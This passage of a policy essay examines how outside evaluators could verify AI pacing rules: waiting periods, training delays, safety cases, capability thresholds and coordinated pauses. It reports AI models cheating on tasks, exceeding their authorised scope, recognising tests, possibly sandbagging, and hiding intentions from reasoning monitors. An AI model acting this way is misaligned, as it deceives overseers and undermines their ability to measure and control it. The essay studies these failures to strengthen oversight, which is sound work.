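Another option is to control where the results go. Code and data from exempt work could stay in a separate store until the wait ended, and nobody could use them to train the next model before then. The evaluator would only have to check whether anything had left the store, not why someone had made it. A 14-day wait would delay safety research very little, since a new alignment method found on the third day could go into the next model on the fifteenth. A 90-day wait could delay the same method by almost three months, so the agency would need a way to release some results early. In either case, the store could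 not contain what researchers learned from the new model and remembered.

### Which of Scher's 28 mechanisms are ready

Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* covers many other kinds of evidence. Of its 28 mechanisms, eight look for secret projects, twelve monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five check what known chips are doing, and three keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher had in mind governments enforcing an international halt, so some of the list, such as sting operations and lie detectors, would be out of place in a company that has invited evaluators in. But many of the others would work for a waiting period too:

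| Mechanism | How an evaluator could use it for a waiting period | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Ask researchers which models they used, and for what | Ready |
| Whistleblowers | Take reports from staff in private | Ready, but rewards and legal protection need a government |
| Signed statements | Have several employees from different divisions state that nobody broke the rule | Ready, but weak against skilled deception |
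| Records on request | Choose which usage logs and meeting notes to see | Ready, if the contract allows it |
| Registered research plans | Compare exempt projects with what the company registered | Ready for known projects |
| Automated code review | Have an AI system screen code and experiment logs for forbidden work | Tools exist, but outsiders cannot yet rely on them |
| Monitoring what models do | Run a classifier over requests and answers to flag AI research | Possible inside the company; proof of full coverage is missing |
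| Checking training data | Confirm that the new model did not produce its successor's data | Needs research |
| Classifying work on chips | Look for research experiments in patterns of power and memory use | Needs research |
| Allowing only approved models | Stop research clusters from running the new model | Needs research |

Scher describes the first three as straightforward to introduce. The last four all check what known chips are doing, the area he says needs the most development. Evaluators who start now will therefore depend mostly on people and ordinary records, although he thinks automated methods, including code review and the monitoring of models' work, would be the best way to watch declared organisations.

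The signed statements are modeled on the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an American law that requires chief executives to certify financial reports each quarter, with criminal penalties for false certification. Scher suggests at least five signatories from different divisions. Anthropic could collect such statements at the end of every wait at almost no cost. Each additional signatory is another person who would have to lie to hide a violation, though this would not stop a determined conspiracy.

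Whistleblowers need more than a private channel for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An evaluator from a non-profit cannot match those payments or protect an employee from dismissal. After OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed, staff may reasonably want both a reward and job protection before they report a violation of the waiting period.

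With automated code review, an AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that no human inspector learned the company's secrets. Outsiders would need to know that the right review ran every time, that nobody had tricked the AI system, and that the system wasn't sabotaging the review. An evaluator inside the company could address some of these concerns by taking the code directly from where engineers store it and running the review independently. The evaluator would still need the usage logs, because the code alone wouldn't show which model had written it.

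### Was the six-week delay a safety measure?

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, saying it wanted to improve security and alignment. This is harder to verify than a waiting period because the claim includes a motive. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as saying Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

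One social media user accused the company of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. The post offered no evidence, but the suspicion is fair. Training runs can start late because chips arrive late, a data set isn't ready or a small trial goes badly, and an outsider can't distinguish these delays from caution.

The public evidence leans towards Anthropic's account. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's share prospectus, published in late October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of the weights. So Anthropic had given a safety reason before the planned month began, in a document where false statements can bring legal liability. The staff moves also support its account, because they took people from the pretraining team, and a company struggling to get a run ready would be unlikely to give those people up.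 Anthropic's claim to have found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues is weaker evidence. The figure doesn't show how serious they were, and the company's own models found many of them.

An embedded evaluator could go further by asking four questions:

1. Was the run ready in November? The evaluator would compare the original plan with the state of the chips, the training data and the trial runs. If the chips could not have started before January, waiting for better security cost nothing.
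2. Who decided to wait, when, and for what reason? Messages and minutes from before the planned start are better evidence than anything written after it.
3. What had to improve before the run could begin? A list of conditions with dates would show whether the start depended on safety work.
4. What did the reserved chips do in the meantime? They might have served customers, or run experiments to improve the delayed model.

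The answers may be mixed. If the run could not have started until mid-December, the evaluator could attribute only the delay after that to safety. Nobody can prove what Anthropic would have done otherwise, but an evaluator could reasonably conclude that a run was ready to start and that the company held it back until it met certain conditions.

Even if Anthropic really starts a training run six weeks late, the model may not be finished six weeks late, since Anthropic could use more chips and train faster. Researchers could also use the wait to improve the training method. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, six weeks of progress adds about 13% to what the same compute can achieve. To count the delay towards a pacing rule, the evaluator would need to check the run's size and end date as well as its start.

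### Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning

Other rules govern training itself. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, another language model often grades what the model did, and the score affects the model's reward. If the grader can read the reasoning and gives lower scores for bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. Companies would then be unable to detect the misbehaviour by monitoring the reasoning.

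OpenAI tries to avoid grading its models' reasoning, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. It says that GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

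The rule that a model's reasoning must be kept out of the grader's input is one of the easiest conduct rules to check, because finding out whether it was broken is much simpler than researching whether the mistake did any harm. An evaluator can read the code that assembles the grader's input, then use a computer to search all the stored inputs, rather than a sample, for text from the model's reasoning. The search would miss reasoning that a model repeated in its answer, which the grader has to read. The evaluator would also need to repeat the search whenever engineers changed the training code, because they could break the rule by accident.

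### A safety argument before each run continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before a company continued any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are common in industries like aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

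The proposal combines the rule on graders with many others. Companies would review training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and attack their own containment systems to find gaps. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Their performance reviews would consider the safety case and how they handled incidents. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

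An evaluator could check much of this without judging whether the model was safe. They could confirm that the document was dated before the work it authorised, use the alert log to check how quickly someone responded each time, and set off a test alert to see whether the run paused.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not require a safety case for pretraining runs like the one Anthropic delayed, or for using a finished model in research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Similarly, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer signs off a risk assessment before a more powerful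 training run, and at both companies the people who can withhold approval are insiders.

Checking whether the argument is any good is much harder. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find difficult to game. He notes that Anthropic already has a framework written for a California law, SB 53, alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the regulator and another for themselves. An embedded evaluator could at least find out which document the staff follow.

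Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". That is a good reason not to treat an approved safety case as proof of safety. But requiring safety cases can still slow a company down if reviewers sometimes refuse to approve them, and an evaluator can count the refusals. OpenAI says its requirements slow its releases, and it gives paused training and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of pacing. The review records would show whether a safety case had stopped the training or the release, or whether executives had decided for other reasons.

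## Checking a rule about what a model can do or tends to do

A company can follow every rule about how it trains a model and still end up with a more dangerous one than it expected. Some pacing rules therefore take effect when a model reaches a specified level of ability or shows a specified kind of misbehaviour. Enforcing these rules requires measuring the model, and evaluators' measurements of the strongest models of 2026 are often too imprecise to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

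### From a threshold to a test

Suppose a rule applies to any model that can do work that takes a skilled person 24 hours. An evaluator needs five steps to turn that sentence into a test:

1. Define the ability. "Can do" might mean succeeding half the time or nearly always.
2. Choose tasks that represent the ability, and find out how long they take skilled people.
3. Draw out the model's best performance, with suitable tools, enough computing time and several attempts.
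4. Estimate how far the result could be from the true value.
5. Compare the result with the threshold, using a method agreed in advance for results that could fall on either side.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure that would suit this rule. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the expert time at which its chance of success is 50%. If h is the horizon and t is the time a task takes an expert, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

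A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate a rule requires. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to six hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. A rule that required 99% reliability would not cover this model for a long time, although a company could already get a lot of research out of it.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A company that can run thousands of copies and recognize a good answer will get more out of the model than a single attempt suggests. An evaluator may also get a low score just because it had worse tools than the company's own engineers, or less time to learn how to use the model.

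METR's page covers public models, and METR sometimes skips a release. An evaluator enforcing a pacing rule would have to test every model, including internal ones.

### A 24-hour threshold applied to two models

METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 24-hour threshold falls well inside the interval. If this is a 95% interval and the errors are roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true value exceeds 24 hours is between a quarter and two fifths, depending on where in the interval the best estimate lies.

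GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated on some tasks. METR's estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Counting cheating as success rather than failure raises the estimate.

| Model | Reading | Hours | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Low end of the interval | 8.5 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's headline figure | At least 16 | Undetermined |
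| Claude Mythos Preview | High end of the interval | 55 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Lowest of three scorings | 11.3 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Middle scoring | 71 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest scoring | Over 270 | Yes |

Neither the companies nor a regulator could show whether either model was over the threshold. If time horizons double every four months, the interval for Mythos Preview spans about 11 months of progress and the range for Sol at least 18. A company could therefore argue for most of a year about whether a rule had taken effect.

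More long tasks would narrow the interval for Mythos Preview, but they take a lot of work to make. Timing three experts on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, and the tasks might be too easy for the next few models. For Sol, the evaluator also has to decide how to interpret cheating, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model can do it. The best remedy is to close the loophole, run the task again, and report the cheating separately as evidence about how the model behaves.

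The rule also has to specify whether the remaining uncertainty counts for or against the company. If the rule takes effect when the high end of the interval passes 24 hours, it covers Mythos Preview now and might slow a company whose model is actually at 12 hours. If it takes effect only when the low end passes 24 hours, that will probably be long after the model has passed the threshold. One compromise would be to require light measures, such as further tests, when the high end passes 24 hours, and to reserve more burdensome measures for stronger evidence.

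Some tests no longer distinguish between the strongest models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score close to the maximum. A saturated test can show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not by how much.

### Abilities and tendencies

A threshold on ability concerns what a model can do when it tries, while other rules concern what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or exceeds its permissions. A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but repeated failure may only mean that nobody has found the right way to ask. To conclude that a model rarely deceives, an evaluator has to know how it behaves in all the situations where people will use it, although one clear deception is enough to show that it sometimes does.

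After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but a model that scores 0% could still fail on rare occasions. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 random tests can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. With 1,200 agents at work, as in July, a 1% rate would mean about 12 agents exceeding their permissions. More tests without a failure would lower the 1% figure, but it would still apply only to situations like those in the tests.

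The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Evidently, each new version needs its own test, even if the previous one did well.

No pacing rule required OpenAI to make that decision, and OpenAI both wrote the standard and ran the tests. The case shows that a company can act on a test of tendency without measuring the exact rate of misbehaviour, because a few clear failures are enough to justify waiting. OpenAI's research may not have slowed, though, since staff could have kept using the model internally.

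### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Astra reportedly recognised tests about half the time. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 5%. If it recognises nine in ten, the measured rate falls to 1%, although its behaviour in real tasks has not improved.

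The evaluator can't correct for this by doubling the measured rate, because nobody knows exactly how often the model recognises a test, or whether recognition changes what it does. The most alarming scenarios, which are often the ones the evaluator cares about most, may also be the easiest for a model to recognise because they look least like ordinary work. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says its case is limited by the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, and current alignment checks to become less effective.

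The same problem affects tests of ability. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's first claim in its case about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities of this kind, though the company concedes that they might have more than it thinks.

One partial remedy is to read the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that a situation looks artificial, the evaluator can set that run aside or make the scenario more realistic. This only works if the model writes down what influences its behaviour. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It estimates that Astra's 50% time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026,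 that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

The figure is rough because Astra gets close to full marks on the tasks. But it suggests that the model can solve some problems without writing out its reasoning, even when they would take a person half an hour. Noticing that a scenario looks like a test probably takes much less thought than that. A clean transcript from Astra is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions than one from an older model that had to write out its steps. Transcripts are still useful for long tasks, where a model can't work everything out without notes.

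### Checkpoints, training data, internals and records of use

Charnock and colleagues recommend checking a model's alignment throughout its lifecycle. Deeper access makes this possible and provides evidence that doesn't depend on the finished model cooperating with a test.

Checkpoints show how a model changed during training. If one checkpoint stays within its permissions and the next does not, the evaluator can look at what the company trained the model on in between. An earlier checkpoint may also be worse at recognising tests, so the evaluator can compare checkpoints to see whether the model started behaving well when it started recognising tests. If a model's score on dangerous tasks falls while its other abilities keep rising, the evaluator has reason to suspect that it is performing below its ability.

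Evaluators can use training data to see what the company rewarded. Tasks that a model could pass by cheating may have taught it to cheat, even if it has not yet done so in a test. Records of internal use cover real work, so the model has no test to recognise. They also cover far more cases than any evaluator could stage, which makes rare misbehaviour easier to find. However, evaluators mostly see what the company's monitoring caught.

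Apollo's work at OpenAI combines several of these. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess in two stages, along with the access that OpenAI will provide for the first:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions | Training data, and records of when OpenAI intervened in training | Training for something else may have taught it indirectly |
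| Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion | Apollo's own tests on released and unreleased models and on checkpoints | The model may recognise the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | The monitoring may have missed it |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Written reasoning, and trials of the monitoring | The model may not write its reasoning down |

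A record of internal use with no attempted subversion is reassuring only if OpenAI would have detected an attempt, so weak support for the fourth claim also weakens the third. Still, using several kinds of evidence is better than relying on a single test, because the training data or the records of a model's work might reveal that it behaved well only in tests. How much the evidence establishes will depend on which models and checkpoints OpenAI selects.

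Goodfire will monitor and debug training by analysing the models' internals, meaning the numbers a network computes between receiving a question and answering it. This work, called interpretability, might help with evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect the pattern of internal activity that appears when a model treats a situation as a test. They can then try suppressing that pattern to see whether the model behaves differently. If it starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, either the good behaviour was sincere or the researchers suppressed the wrong pattern, and current methods often cannot distinguish the two. For a pacing rule, evidence from internals is most useful as a reason to distrust a good test result,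 and it is not yet strong enough to replace testing.

### How access changed METR's view of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how access affects a judgement about a threshold. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

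The 186-page August report covers February to July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is points out, and kept its rating for automated research at "low", with less confidence than before. Part of its case is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. It says two of these make the problem only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but a model that could recognise and pass every test might weaken several at once.

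Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in an argument but can't discover evidence that the company left out.

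METR had much more access for its review of the section on automated research. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it interviewed staff and saw data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

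Much of the difference came from models that the public could not see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Scores from the internal models make it hard to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Someone who saw only the public models could still believe this, thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The internal scores also raised the estimated speed-up since October 2025 from about 1.7x, in one of Anthropic's own model reports, to 1.9x.

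Even with 11 weeks of access, METR could not estimate the speed-up precisely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's 95% interval for the speed-up in benchmark scores as 1.5x to 2.8x, and its overall estimate as about 2x, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. If a pacing rule took effect when progress doubled in speed, these estimates would not settle whether it applied. METR says its estimate might be too high because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster.

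Access also helped METR discount weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. An outsider who had seen only the polls might have inferred a much larger speedup than METR did.

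The public cannot repeat most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This creates a conflict for a pacing rule, because the evidence that a company is speeding up may also show other companies how to do so.

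### What OpenAI's perplexity figures can show about pace

A single number that reveals little about method would avoid some of that conflict. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI published perplexity measurements for its models on 22 November.

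To calculate log-perplexity, a developer runs the model on text it did not see in training and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the whole text, which is the same as the pretraining loss measured on unseen text. Lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was about 37%.

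| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

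The series can show whether pretraining is speeding up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the figure hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The measure also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. For that reason, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, called it a much better guide than compute alone.

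But the long flat stretch in perplexity is also the strongest argument against relying on it. During those years, OpenAI built its reasoning models, mostly through reinforcement learning, and the models became far more capable. An evaluator who watched only perplexity would have reported that progress had nearly stopped. The common limits Pachocki has proposed would also use other measurements, and one milestone for moving beyond them might be a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

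Mint's *Explained* lists several other weaknesses that OpenAI concedes. One is that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, since some text is unpredictable. If that value were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error, while going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed only 21%. If it were 0.40, the two steps would be nearly equal, at 17% and 14%. A regulator could therefore see the value fall by the same amount twice and not know that the second fall mattered much more.

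*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can also rank models wrongly, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose one model's first choice of token is right 70% of the time. The model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 in those cases, but only 0.01 when its first choice is wrong. Its log-perplexity is 1.46. A more cautious model's first choice is right 60% of the time, and it gives the right token a probability of 0.6 in those cases and 0.2 otherwise. Its log-perplexity is 0.95, which is better, even though it makes more mistakes.

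Comparing companies' scores takes more work, because they divide text into tokens differently. A model that scores 0.8 with tokens averaging four bytes of text would score 1.0 with tokens averaging five, if it predicted the text equally well. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text with the same tokens, and reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, suggested measuring error per byte in future. Anthropic has not published its figures, and thezvi thinks securities law may make that difficult before mid-December, because the company has just sold shares to the public.

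An embedded evaluator could check such figures more easily than it could check a time horizon. If the error varies by about 1.5 from token to token, ten million independent tokens would measure the average to within about 0.001, easily enough to tell 0.76 from 0.75. Real tokens are not independent, so the evaluator would need more text, but the calculation takes far less work than building week-long tasks.

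Under a cap on perplexity, the evaluator would also have to watch for companies making their models look worse than they are, whereas with ordinary benchmarks companies are tempted to train on the test to raise their scores. A company could submit an earlier checkpoint, or leave out of its training data the kind of text it expects in the test. Evaluators could guard against this by choosing fresh text from many sources after training ends, and by testing every checkpoint they can find on it, starting with the ones researchers use.

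## Turning an evaluator's finding into a slowdown across companies

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a company's unreleased model has passed an agreed threshold. Under the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI have announced, the company decides how to respond, and its rivals don't have to do anything. A pacing agreement between several companies has to settle who else is told of the finding, who decides on a response, and how quickly. It also has to set out what the company may contest, what its rivals must do, and what ends any restriction.

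### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett worked through most of these questions in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) still calls theirs the most developed proposal for a pause.

The scheme starts when a frontier model fails tests for dangerous abilities. Its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models, and holds back their release. The developer also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their similar models. Meanwhile, the first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

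Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells other companies | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The developer or a third party | The developer, by publishing the results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
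| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the companies | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The current arrangements are closest to the first version. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but to become a mutual auditor it would need a contract with each company that let it tell the other about a failed test and required both to stop until METR allowed them to resume. Neither company has announced a clause like that.

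Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor the best compromise between what would help society and what companies might accept, but they think the law should eventually require pauses. A company can break a contract and pay the penalty, which may be cheaper than pausing if the model is worth billions. They also admit that the expected benefits are based on plausible reasoning, because nobody had tried the scheme.

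### Who decides, and what a company may contest

The legislation that Amodei outlined in November resembles the fourth version. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a government agency or approved third parties would test and audit frontier models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could follow clear procedures to block its release, training or internal use. They could also block training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

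The heads of three leading AI companies broadly agree on the need for a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to dangerous models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the government alone should have the final say.

Whoever decides will sometimes be wrong, so a company needs a way to contest a finding. It might show that the evaluator tested the wrong version of a model, or that the result was too imprecise to show that the model crossed the threshold. It should not be able to contest the threshold itself, because then every finding would restart the negotiation that set it.

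If an appeal suspended the pause, almost every company would appeal. A better rule would start a temporary pause immediately and end it unless the regulator confirmed it by a fixed date. Honest companies would sometimes lose a few weeks to a false alarm, so these pauses should be easy to reverse. Most would be, since a company can save a checkpoint and resume training from it later.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to give Anthropic 90 minutes to take its Fable and Mythos models offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Amazon had warned of a way round Fable's safeguards that could expose the model's hacking abilities. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety group FAR.AI, said the process felt "very ad hoc". Ninety minutes is too short to hear most appeals, so a regulator that might have to act this fast should publish its criteria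 beforehand.

### How much models improve during the delay

METR has found that the length of the software tasks models can do doubles about every four months, or 122 days. Over t days it grows by a factor of 2^(t/122), which is about 1.67 over 90 days and 1.08 over 14 days. If a model passes a 24-hour threshold just after a check, models would be able to do tasks of about 40 hours by the next check if checks are quarterly, or about 26 hours if they are fortnightly.

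The check is only the start. Suppose testing takes 10 days, the company has 14 days to respond, the regulator takes seven days to decide, and all the companies need three more days to stop. The table shows the worst case, with and without a temporary stop that starts before the company responds:

| Time between checks | When the stop begins | Total delay | Length of task when everyone has stopped |
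|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | After the regulator's decision | 124 days | 49 hours |
| 90 days | After the test | 103 days | 43 hours |
| 14 days | After the regulator's decision | 48 days | 32 hours |
| 14 days | After the test | 27 days | 28 hours |

A temporary stop makes a larger difference when checks are fortnightly rather than quarterly, because the response and the decision then take up almost half of the delay. With quarterly checks, most of the delay comes before anyone notices the problem.

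These intervals would also become less adequate if AI research sped up. If the doubling time fell to two months, task length would grow about 2.8 times between quarterly checks. A rule could instead limit the growth between checks. A 10% limit would require a check every 17 days at the present rate and about every eight days at the faster one.

The smooth curve is an average, though. At any one company, ability rises in steps as new models arrive, so evaluators should also test whenever a checkpoint is much better than the last or the company is about to start using a new model. Current tests are too imprecise to detect growth of 8%. Fortnightly checks would be more useful for rules that an evaluator can verify from records, such as a compute cap or a waiting period.

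### What rivals have to do

How other companies should respond depends on the finding. If one company has exceeded a compute cap, slowing its rivals would punish them for something they didn't do. If a model has gained a dangerous ability, rivals that use similar methods may be close to developing it too. An accident may reveal a fault that several companies share. Amodei writes that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and Anthropic did this when it reviewed its own security tests.

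Alaga and Schuett don't define which models are "similar" enough to fall under a pause. They suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or compute. A broad definition could stop the whole industry whenever one model failed, but a narrow one would let a rival continue after slightly changing its model. An alternative would be to make every frontier company run the same test within a few days and stop only if its own model failed. That would be slower than an automatic pause, but companies might be more willing to accept it.

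Companies could also abuse the trigger. A leading company might falsely report that its model failed a test in order to hold back competitors, and a company that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Letting only the evaluator trigger a pause would also help. The evaluator's notice to rivals should name the ability and the test but leave out how the model acquired the ability, because those details could help rivals reproduce it.

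### Lifting the rule and the jump that could follow

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could make a small change, narrowly pass the original test and resume. Someone other than the companies should decide when the model has passed, because rivals will want to resume before the company whose model failed does.

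A company may be able to make up much of the time it loses during a pause. Any chip time it leaves unused is gone, but it can keep buying chips, use them to produce training data, and improve its methods on small models. Alaga and Schuett warn that such improvements could combine into a sudden jump in ability when the pause ends.

If a company's compute grows 5x a year and its algorithms become 3x as efficient each year, its effective compute grows about 3.9x in six months. After a six-month pause, the company could train its first new model with about 3.9x the effective compute of its last one. It would have reached the same point without the pause, but it would probably have built intermediate models on the way that evaluators could have studied.

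Shorter delays also set a company back by less than their full length. At the same rate of growth, a company that waits six weeks has about 20% more compute when it starts, so a training run planned for 90 days would take 75. The company would recover about 15 of the 42 days it waited.

Companies can store compute by using it to generate training data. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could do 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If half of them produced training data throughout a 90-day pause, about 1.6 × 10^26 operations would have gone into the next model before its training began, which is more than the example's cap of 10^26.

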